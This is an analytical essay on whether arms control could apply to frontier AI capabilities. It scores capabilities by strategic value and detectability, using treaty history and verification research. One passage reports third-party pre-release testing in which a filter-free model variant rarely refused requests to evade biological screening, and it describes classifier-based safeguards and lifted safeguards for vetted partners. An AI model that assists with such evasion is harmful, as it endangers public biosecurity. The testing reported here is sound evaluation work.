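# Mapping AI capabilities by strategic value and by how detectable their development is

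## The question, the two axes and what counts as one capability

Arms control is the practice of states agreeing to limit the development, number, supply or wartime use of weapons. Scholars now ask whether it could extend to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Several abilities of these models bear on national security. Cyber offence is the ability to break into or damage other people's computer systems. Biological uplift is an increase, due to AI, in a person's or group's ability to make or use a biological weapon. Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help.

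A state considering a treaty on an AI capability has to judge the capability's strategic value and its detectability, which are the two axes of the map. Strategic value is how much a state gains by having the capability, or loses by forgoing it while rivals do not. Detectability is the chance that outsiders learn of the capability's development early enough to respond. The question is what a capability's position on the map implies for the chance that a treaty would restrain the states that sign it.

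The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show why both axes matter. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The negotiators had other disagreements, and neither number came from a scientist. Still, the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

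No standard version of this map has been published, and a position on it is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement. The value axis draws mainly on Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS that examines how much states want a limit and how feasible the limit is. The detectability axis draws mainly on *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, which examines how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how much an inspection would reveal.

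In its simplest form, the map gives one prediction for each corner. Where value is low and detection is easy, a treaty should be easy to reach and should last. The ban on permanently blinding lasers fits this prediction. Armies lose little by complying because they can still dazzle an enemy temporarily, and states rely on their own intelligence to check compliance. Where value is high and detection is easy, a treaty should be hard to negotiate but enforceable, because each side can see whether the other is complying. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleship tonnage without any inspectors, since heavy guns and armour distinguished a warship from a merchant ship while it was still being built.

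When a capability has low value and its development is hard to detect, states should reach treaties that rest on good faith. They sign because they give up little, and the treaty is safe only until one of them quietly decides the capability is more valuable. When value is high and detection is poor, every state has a reason to cheat and has to assume that its rivals are cheating, so the map predicts no treaty on development. Vaynman and Volpe cite the superpowers' failure to curb anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War as an example.

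### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips to run it has the model.

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Over weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

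Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Analysts count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and describe a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Since chips differ, they convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. The compute of a training run is then a product of four numbers:

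compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Fifty thousand H100-equivalents running for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) at 40 per cent of peak speed deliver about 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that run's total. A developer who wants to avoid detection could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 chips in 300 days, or might split the run across several sites connected by a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips could be combined in this way.

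Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples from one field, such as radiology. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by people or a program. The automatic version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as scaffolding (code and tools that let a model plan, browse and act on a computer) and filters that block harmful requests.

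A developer can keep a model for internal use, sell access through a website or programming interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or publish it as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Powerful models now depend less on huge training runs. Since 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from reasoning systems, which use more compute when they are run. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is also cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps others catch up.

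### What a treaty can limit

States have written agreements covering every stage of a weapon's life cycle. Most of the earlier examples below appear in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international security arrangements.

| Stage | What states restrict | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Materials and equipment | Inspections of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Number and location of AI chips |
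| Development | Research, testing, production | The 1963 test ban | Training runs above a compute threshold |
| Possession | Whether a state may hold a weapon, or how many | The START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Holding the weights of a model with a named ability |
| Spread | Transfer to other states or groups | The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls | Publishing weights or selling access |
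| Use | Conduct in war | The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons | Attacks on, say, hospital networks |

One treaty can cover several rows. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. A treaty can also permit a capability and require only notice of it. Daley's test case is a US–Chinese agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set size and submits it to monitoring. Both sides keep building but lose some of the advantage of surprise.

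Proposals for AI tend to focus on the top rows of the table. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A recurring idea in them is that chips could play the part that fissile material plays in nuclear control, as the scarce physical input that governments can count. The idea is attractive because officials can put a seal on a chip or a camera in a data centre, but they have no comparable way to monitor a capability.

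Whatever the stage, states want verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. Even after a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, governments might cooperate only if they could check on one another, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart examine how to check where chips are, whether known chips are running a large training run, and whether a test result comes from the model its owner claims to have tested. Only the last of these checks directly concerns a capability. They describe the size of a training run as a proxy for risk, chosen partly because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

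### Detecting development, possession and use

Outsiders can learn of a capability while someone is building it, once someone has it, or when someone uses it. The same capability can be easy to notice at one of these stages and nearly invisible at another.

A large pre-training run leaves physical traces because it takes chips, electricity, cooling and coordination. Daley calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event". The traces show that someone is training a model, but not what the model is learning.

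Possession is harder to see, because a set of weights is a file that its holder can copy and move, unlike a missile silo. The public knows a good deal about what commercial laboratories hold because they choose to announce their models to attract customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about systems that companies run only internally, and a military laboratory would have even less reason to publish.

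The use of a capability may be obvious, as when a power grid fails, or may go unnoticed for months, as when data is quietly stolen. Even an obvious attack does not reveal who carried it out or whether AI played a part. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless suggest that states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit AI capabilities, because observing effects does not require inspectors inside laboratories. They acknowledge that, with this approach, a state can respond only after the damage is done.

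The detectability axis concerns development because others need time to respond to a violation. A regime that finds a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model provides, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning". Whether detection comes early enough depends on breakout time, the time between deciding to violate an agreement and having the prohibited capability. If a violator needs 60 days and is detected on day 20, the others have 40 days to act. If the violator needs only a week of fine-tuning, detection on day 20 is too late.

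### What to enter on the map

There is little question about what to plot for nuclear weapons, because a state must eventually turn nuclear material into a warhead, and that step has no civilian purpose. The earlier steps overlap heavily with peaceful technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and a weapons programme can look like an energy programme for years.

General-purpose AI need not have any such step, because a single training run can yield skill in programming, biology and hacking together. Developers also test for all of them at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separately assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capability for the same release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the results on OpenAI's own scale, where Critical ranks above High. GPT-6.2 Astra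 is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol has the same cyber and biological ratings but falls below High for self-improvement. Neither "GPT-6.2 Astra" nor "AI" therefore has a single place on the map, so a usable entry must specify a capability level, an actor and a development route.

The level matters because a term like "cyber offence" covers separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker needs both to find a flaw in software and to build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a level precisely. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level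 goal alone. Biology also needs precise levels. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, though it said this second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The actor matters because people with different access to the same weights have different capabilities. Anthropic released that June model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that detect cyber and biological requests and route them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* of September 2026 describes the same arrangement for version 5.1. For its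 *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio tested several variants of one GPT-6.2 Astra checkpoint. An early variant with the outer filters off rarely refused requests to evade biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time, but the underlying knowledge was in the weights throughout. A government that holds the weights, or can compel the company that does, therefore belongs at a different place on the map from one that buys a subscription.

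The development route has the largest effect on detectability, as cyber offence shows. One route to cyber offence is training a general model. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, on security tasks. Its hacking ability emerged from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Outsiders can notice a training run that large, but they can't distinguish it from a run for an office assistant. Such a model also has very high strategic value, because a state that gave it up would lose its programming and research abilities as well as its hacking ability.

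A fine-tuned specialist is a separate entry. A team makes one by post-training an existing model, perhaps an open-weight one, on attacks. This requires no new pre-training run, which is the most visible part of AI development, so a ban would be much harder to check. A state would also give up less under a ban, since it could keep its general models.

The team can also leave the weights unchanged and add scanning software, a store of known exploits, and access to networks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes the model's Critical rating depend on having "the right tools and access". This development is ordinary software work. Outsiders would have almost nothing to detect before the first attack, and much of the strategic value would lie in the operators and the access they already hold.

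People can disagree about how a capability was developed even when the model is famous. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from a research breakthrough or larger pre-training. It offers the hypothesis, which may be wrong, that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, a method that suits the task well. Anthropic had announced this model and discussed it publicly, but inspectors enforcing a treaty that banned training for attack and allowed general training would have to settle the same question about a model whose owner wanted to hide it.

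## Scoring strategic value

A scorer can judge the strategic value of an entry on the map once the entry names a capability level, an actor and a development route. Lawyers and political scientists have studied centuries of attempts to limit weapons to learn which features made states willing to give one up. Their lists of features overlap enough that a scorer can draw a set of questions from them.

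### Why states give up some weapons and keep others

In their CNAS study, Scharre and Lamberth separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. They judge desirability by weighing a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness. A weapon has high military value if it is effective, gives access or abilities that nothing else gives, or provides a decisive advantage in battle. It is horrible if it injures people inhumanely, strikes civilians along with soldiers, or upsets the political order.

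Feasibility depends on whether states can say clearly what they are giving up, comply, and verify that others comply, and on how many states have to join. Good intentions do not guarantee compliance. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of Lamberth and Scharre's study, describes how Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

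Of these factors, only military value belongs on the value axis. Verification belongs to detectability, and a scorer should note horribleness separately because it makes states more willing to give up a weapon, whereas military value makes them less willing. A bullet that leaves glass in the body is horrible because X-rays do not show the fragments, and it disables a soldier no better than an ordinary bullet, so it is easy to give up. When a weapon is both horrible and useful, a single combined score would hide the conflict that determines whether states give it up.

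The law professor Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six criteria for judging whether a weapon is likely to resist regulation: effectiveness, novelty, deployment (how far armies have built the weapon into their operations), medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness and notoriety. He suggests that effectiveness matters most and divides it into access, the ability to reach a previously unreachable enemy, and dominance, the ability to win battles or wars. Flamethrowers score well on access because they reach around corners and into bunkers. Despite long campaigns against incendiary weapons, states have agreed only to restrict their use near civilians.

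The legal scholar Crootof (2015) finds eight traits that make a complete ban on a weapon more likely to succeed. A ban has better odds if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, is ineffective, or does a job that armies can do another way. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, earlier rules exist, the public is concerned, and enough states commit themselves. She does not weight these traits. Her main addition to Watts's list is the availability of substitutes. She finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could, at the time, do something no other weapon could. States were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing to ban bombing once they had aeroplanes.

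Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapon is more horrible, and controlling it more desirable, if it threatens the political order. Watts finds that attempts to ban disruptive weapons, from the crossbow to the submarine, have nearly always failed. Both can be true because the powers a disruptive weapon threatens want to ban it, while their challengers want to have it. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow protected mounted nobles, and Britain had the most to lose from submarines because it had the leading navy. A disruptive capability's value score is therefore likely to differ sharply between states.

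### A formula for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for goods and technologies:

Strategic Level of Asset = Importance * Externality * Nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the size of the benefits or risks that firms and individual military services ignore in their own decisions. Nationalization is how much those effects favour one nation over its rivals. All three are continuous, although Ding and Dafoe illustrate them with ones and zeros. Aircraft engines score 1 × 1 × 1. The international fusion project ITER scores 1 × 1 × 0, because any gains will spread among the 35 participating nations. Steel since the 1990s scores 1 × 0 × 0.

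The formula multiplies the three factors, so a zero on one makes the total zero even if the other two are high. If the factors were added, ITER would score two out of three and look fairly strategic.

Ding and Dafoe identify assets that need attention from the top of government because firms and armed services will handle them badly alone. The map is meant to show how valuable a capability is, which is a different question. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but Ding and Dafoe don't count them as strategic because most countries can easily build or buy them. They also exclude various types of missile. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, since governments have already taken their effects into account. Copying these results onto the map would rate some of the most valuable weapons too low on strategic value.

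Parts of the theory are still useful for scoring value, including the idea that some factors multiply and what Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic, in which early leaders build up advantages that latecomers struggle to match. For example, much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters lies in the organisations that make them, so a rival cannot acquire it by stealing blueprints. Ding and Dafoe also show that a technology's effect depends on its user. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off.

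### Eight questions for a scorer

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Effect | What can the holder do to an enemy that it could not do before? |
| Reliability | Does the capability work in ordinary conditions, with ordinary users, against an enemy who is prepared? |
| Control over the effect | Can the user aim it and stop it, or might it harm the user's own side? |
| Lack of substitutes | How much worse is the next best way to reach the same goal? |
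| Exclusivity | Can the holder keep it from rivals? |
| Duration | How long will it be before rivals copy it or find a defence? |
| Defensive use | Does it protect the holder, including by deterring an attack? |
| Economic worth | What would the civilian economy lose if the state gave it up? |

For each question, the scorer answers low, medium or high and writes down the reason. "High" always means higher strategic value. The scale has only three levels because finer scores would imply a measurement that nobody has made.

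The answers do not simply add up. Effect, reliability and control multiply, as in Ding and Dafoe's formula, because a devastating weapon that usually fails or rebounds on its user is worth little. Substitutes then determine how much of the remaining worth a state would lose under a ban:

loss from a ban = results with the capability − results with the next best means

Suppose a state's missiles could destroy 90 of 100 targets and its bombers could destroy 80. Giving up the missiles would reduce the number of targets it could destroy by 10, or by 90 if it had no bombers.

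Exclusivity and duration need careful scoring because strategic value covers both what a state gains by having a capability and what it loses by forgoing it. If rivals can copy a capability within a year, being first brings only a small gain, but a state that forgoes it may still lose heavily because it will soon be the only one without it. The score should follow whichever is larger, the gain or the loss. Defensive use or economic worth can also keep a score high even when the capability is poor in attack.

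Scorers will often be unsure of a capability's strategic value, especially for new technology, and should then record a range rather than a medium score. In a later paper, *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his criteria to weapons that choose their own targets. He concluded that states were unlikely to accept specific regulation soon, above all because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be. States tend to keep an option whose value they cannot yet judge. But Lamberth and Scharre argue that armies can more easily renounce a weapon they do not yet rely on, so scorers should also say whether the capability is already in service.

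### Value to a great power, a weak state and an armed group

The same capability can deserve different scores for different states. Ding and Dafoe note that an asset's strategic level depends on a state's strategy, for example whether it relies on a land army, a navy or its economy. A state's wealth also matters, mostly because it affects which substitutes the state can afford.

Crootof reports that many people attribute the relative success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to the weapons' low military value "for powerful states", especially compared with newer arms. The qualification matters because a great power with precise missiles and a large air force has other ways to achieve most military aims. A weak state may have no other way to threaten a stronger neighbour, so it would give up much more by signing the same ban. The great power can therefore propose the ban while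 giving up little, and the weak state has reason to suspect its motives.

Armed groups without a state judge weapons by different standards. They may need a weapon to work only once, and a group that wants to spread terror may not care whether the weapon can spare bystanders. They also worry less about retaliation, because a group with no territory offers few targets. A government has to expect retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always brought violations by the other.

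Armed groups do not sign arms treaties, but a capability's value to them affects what states want. A government may support limits on a capability of little use to its own army because it fears what an armed group could do with it. The scorer should therefore score the capability's value to each important type of actor separately. The scores for states that make or use the capability matter most for a treaty. Crootof points out that unless those states join, even a ban that most countries ratify can hardly count as successful.

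### When military and economic value come together

The questions above come mostly from the history of weapons, and AI is also a source of economic growth. It is fair to object that a state might accept the military cost of a treaty and still refuse the economic cost. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper first posted in December 2025, develops this argument by comparing AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions. Three of them bear directly on value:

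| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Mainly military, limited | Military, high | Military and economic, extreme |
| Convergence of motives | Mainly military, beside a large civil industry | Mainly military, beside a civil power sector | Military and economic |
| Substitutes | Yes, conventional weapons | Partial | None |

The other five are dual use, verification, reputational costs, entry barriers and time scale. Dasdan concludes that AI fares worse than the earlier cases on most of the eight. Economic competition would still drive development if states settled their military rivalry, and military rivalry would still drive it if companies agreed to slow down.

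Dasdan describes the entries as the author's own qualitative assessment, and some of them overlap. AI's combination of military and economic worth appears under both strategic value and convergence, and it is closely related to the "inseparable" entry under dual use, so these three rows are not independent findings.

The comparison also treats AI as a single thing, which hides large differences between capabilities. During the industrial era, states tried to limit submarines and poison gas without trying to limit engines or chemistry, as the CNAS study points out. Some of those limits failed because of how the weapons worked in war, not because the underlying technology was general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe add that military uses of AI differ in how long a lead lasts. Image recognition for reconnaissance builds on open civilian research, so rivals can catch up quickly. A lead may last longer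 where AI has to work inside a complex weapon system.

Each capability should have separate military and economic scores, and an assessment of a treaty should count only the economic value that the treaty would remove. A cap on all large training runs would deprive a state of both kinds of value, whereas a narrow ban on fine-tuning models for attack would remove much less economic value.

Dasdan raises another possibility, that a state that won a race by rushing might deploy a system it could not control, which could make the expected value of winning negative. This holds only if the danger is large enough and governments take it into account, and Dasdan considers the second condition more doubtful. Negotiators act on the value they perceive, so a government that expects to stay in control will give advanced AI a high score even if its confidence is misplaced.

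### Two weapons scored

Blinding lasers and intercontinental missiles show how the questions work. The example takes a great power in 1995, just before the laser ban.

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the United States had, by some estimates, spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of a rifle-mounted model for $85,000 to $100,000 each, and said the weapon could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. No country was then known to have fielded such weapons in significant numbers.

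Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, concluded from interviews with people in the US programmes that the weapons had very limited military use. On a battlefield full of armour, forces already relied mainly on guided weapons. In smaller conflicts, the lasers' size, weight, cost and reliability were drawbacks. Hitting a sniper's eye would require lining the beam up exactly with the sniper's scope.

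The US Army's chief lawyer had taken a more favourable view in a 1988 opinion, *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), which appears in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The opinion was about legality, but it also described a more powerful laser as having useful military effects, such as greater range against enemy sensors, and acknowledged that fog, dust and protective equipment would weaken the beam. Watts mentions studies that expected blinding lasers to severely affect soldiers' morale. He adds that wind and gravity hardly affect a laser beam, although it can only reach targets that other direct-fire weapons could also reach.

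The first two columns below show how a sceptic and a supporter could reasonably score the laser from this evidence. The third shows the missile's scores.

| Question | Laser, sceptic | Laser, supporter | Intercontinental missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Low: a rifle can also disable the soldier | Medium: harms sensors and morale too | High: reaches another continent in about half an hour |
| Reliability | Low: heavy, costly and untried | Medium: weather weakens it, wind does not | Medium to high: well tested, never used in a nuclear war |
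| Control over the effect | Medium: injury varies with distance | High: the beam goes where the user points it | Medium: accurate, but the user cannot call it back |
| Lack of substitutes | Low: rifles, guided weapons, dazzlers | Medium: few other ways to damage sensors silently | Medium: bombers and submarines can also deliver warheads |
| Exclusivity | Low: a Chinese firm was already advertising one | Low: same reason | Medium: few states can build them |
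| Duration | Low: goggles and filters | Low: same reason | High: defences remain weak |
| Defensive use | Low | Medium: counters enemy optics and snipers | High: deterrence |
| Economic worth | None: civilian lasers stay legal | None: same reason | Low to medium: related rockets launch satellites |
| **Overall** | **Low** | **Medium** | **High** |

The two laser scorers agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over what the weapon is for. The sceptic is scoring a device that blinds soldiers, and the supporter is scoring one that disables sensors and may also blind the soldiers behind them. The sceptic's entry is the right one for judging the treaty, because the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind "unenhanced vision" permanently, meaning eyes without binoculars or gunsights. States could keep lasers aimed at optical equipment, and Human Rights Watch believed that the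 Pentagon had worded its policy statement that September to protect every existing US laser programme.

Dazzlers, the temporarily blinding lasers that armies may still use, complicate the question of substitutes because they differ from the banned lasers partly in the distance at which they are used. Drollette (2014) explains that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage eyes at 50 metres. If the permitted weapon is this similar to the banned one, states gave up even less than the sceptic's score suggests.

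The missile's overall score is less open to dispute, but honest scorers could still disagree. One might score the missile with its nuclear warhead, while another might score only the rocket, which is an expensive way to deliver ordinary explosives. A country with many submarines would also lose less than one that depends on land-based missiles.

Scorers can also disagree about whether to score a state's first missile or its thousandth. The first few dozen may deter an attack, while the thousandth adds little. This helps explain how the United States and Russia could accept the New START treaty, which let both keep a very valuable weapon but capped the number deployed. A scorer assessing such a limit should score the value of what the state gives up.

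### A ban does not prove that a weapon had little value

The map predicts that states will more readily ban weapons of low strategic value. If a scorer assigns a weapon low value because states banned it, that prediction can never fail, and the map explains nothing. Some of the literature encourages this kind of scoring. Crootof, for example, quotes an observation from 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness", which implies that banned weapons were poor weapons.

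Human Rights Watch has since described blinding lasers as having been on the cusp of full-scale production and deployment when they were banned, although today the ban looks like an easy sacrifice of a marginal weapon. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, reported that the United States reversed a 22-year-old policy to join 43 other nations in approving the ban, after senior Clinton administration officials intervened. Watts thinks states may have concluded, after careful thought, that the lasers' advantages did not justify the suffering. But political pressure, disgust at the injuries and the narrow wording of the ban could have led states to ban a more useful weapon too.

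The pattern also has clear exceptions. Crootof points to the chemical weapons ban, one of the more effective bans even though the weapons had proved useful in many situations. The United States long argued that anti-personnel landmines had military value, but in 2014 it pledged to stop producing or acquiring the mines that the Mine Ban Convention prohibits.

Expert opinion after a ban is weak evidence too, because a ban can change how people see a weapon. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to explain the prohibition on biological weapons by calling the weapons indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty. An officer trained on such a manual may sincerely regard the weapons as useless, partly because of the ban.

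A rule's failure also doesn't prove that the weapon it restricted was strategically valuable. Rules on submarine warfare failed partly because submarines were useful, but also because the rules were impractical. They required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it, which left the submarine exposed even to lightly armed merchant ships.

Scorers can avoid most of this trouble by using evidence from before the negotiations, such as budgets, purchase plans, battlefield results and spending on defences. British ground troops received protective goggles in the 1991 Gulf War because their commanders feared that Iraq had lasers, which is better evidence of the weapon's perceived worth than anything written after 1995. Scorers should treat budgets with some scepticism. The United States spent $400 million on tactical lasers because of what the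 Pentagon hoped for, but the money had not produced any fully fielded systems. The early evidence supports a score between low and medium, with real uncertainty. The scorer should write down this score and its uncertainty before looking at what the treaty did.

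## Scoring detectability and the cost of inspection

Scoring detectability requires judging whether outsiders can see an activity and whether they can tell what it is for. A satellite photograph may show a factory clearly and still leave analysts unsure whether it makes tractors or tanks. Seeing the factory depends largely on who is watching and with what equipment, while telling what it makes depends mainly on the technology being produced. Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling military from civilian uses distinguishability.

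### Four attributes of distinguishability

Vaynman and Volpe break distinguishability into four attributes, which a scorer can turn into questions:

| Attribute | Question | Low distinguishability | High distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Do the military and civilian versions look different or give off different signals? | Small or identical | Large or different |
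| Development pathway | Do makers use the same equipment and methods for both? | Overlapping | Divergent |
| Deployment pattern | Do users place and operate the two versions differently? | Similar | Distinct |
| Conversion speed | How quickly could a state turn the civilian version into a weapon? | Fast | Slow |

Disguise is usually possible but makes a capability less useful, and the size of that loss matters. A navy could once make a metal warship pass for a merchant vessel, but the changes made it a worse warship. Conversion speed also matters, because a slow conversion lengthens the breakout time.

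In the Vaynman and Volpe code book, the coder first defines the technology and its boundaries, then traces its history and divides that history into periods wherever the technology's character changed. For each period, the coder scores the four attributes, combines the scores into one grade of high or low, and records any attempt to limit the technology. Finally, the coder checks whether a different definition would have changed the grade.

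No formula combines the four attributes into a grade. For air defence, all four support a high grade. Anti-aircraft missiles carry warheads and precise guidance that research rockets lack. Military radar has to be more accurate than the radar that air traffic controllers use. Missile batteries sit beside command posts and early-warning systems, and engineers cannot quickly adapt civilian equipment to the job. When the attributes support different grades, the coder decides which matters most and gives a reason. Military and civilian satellites of the 1960s had similar hardware, which suggests a low grade, but Vaynman and Volpe grade them high because their orbits and signals revealed their purposes.

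A scorer can follow the same steps for the map, but should compare the prohibited activity with the permitted activity that most resembles it. Treaties don't always draw the line between military and civilian uses, since some ban one missile and allow another.

### Monitoring that is both sufficient and tolerable

A detectability score can mislead if it assumes inspections that the other state will never allow. An inspector with enough access to detect cheating may also learn how low the army's supplies are or where the head of state sleeps. The disclosure cost is the damage a state suffers when inspection reveals secrets that the treaty doesn't cover.

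Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the cost of inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the outcome that arming would bring. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why rivals rarely do this. Although a government cannot easily prove its intentions, it can allow inspections to prove that it is not building a weapon.

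They model a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. The first state weighs the rewards of the deal against its chance of building the weapon before anyone notices. The rival weighs the deal against attacking, or building up its own forces, with the help of whatever monitoring has taught it. The deal holds only if the level of monitoring falls between two limits:

lowest level that deters cheating ≤ level of monitoring ≤ highest level that is safe for the inspected state

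Coe and Vaynman call the lower limit the transparency requirement and the upper limit the security requirement. If the rival's own intelligence already reaches the lower limit, the two states can make a "closed" deal with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the monitored state admits inspectors or cooperates in some other way. If the upper limit is below the lower one, no level of monitoring can meet both requirements, so there is no deal.

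A calculation much simpler than their model shows what moves the lower limit. Suppose a state would gain 60 units from an undetected violation and lose 40 if its rival caught it in time. Cheating does not pay if

p × 40 ≥ (1 − p) × 60

where p is the chance of getting caught. The rival therefore needs p to be at least 60 per cent. If the weapon were worth only 20 units, about 33 per cent would do. A capability with high strategic value thus needs better detection than one with low value, so a scorer cannot say whether a given chance of detection is good enough without looking at the value axis.

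The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however quickly the state could build it. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of a violation at once. It would be no worse off than without a treaty, because without one the other state would have armed anyway, and both would have saved money until the violation. A short breakout time therefore raises the level of monitoring a deal needs but does not rule a deal out. The result is weaker in practice, because a rival that let its own defences lapse under the treaty would be worse off when the violation came.

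In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed more access than Saddam Hussein could safely allow. Foreign intelligence alone could not confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, although it had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

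Britain faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown that close supervision of land and air forces could work. Britain still refused to admit inspectors, because they would have discovered how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of protection, might then have stopped believing in it. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but did not limit armies or air forces.

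The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce how much an inspection reveals. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea after American officials considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right. It might have let them into a breakfast cereal factory, for example. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. Their first stages were identical, and opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25's design. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, American engineers solved this with an X-ray scanner at the factory gate. It measured the second stage, which differed between the missiles, and revealed little else. Both governments came to see the remaining harm from disclosure as small.

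Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share shows that the cases were important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection arrangements would have prevented. They chose the settings for variety and did not examine every failed negotiation.

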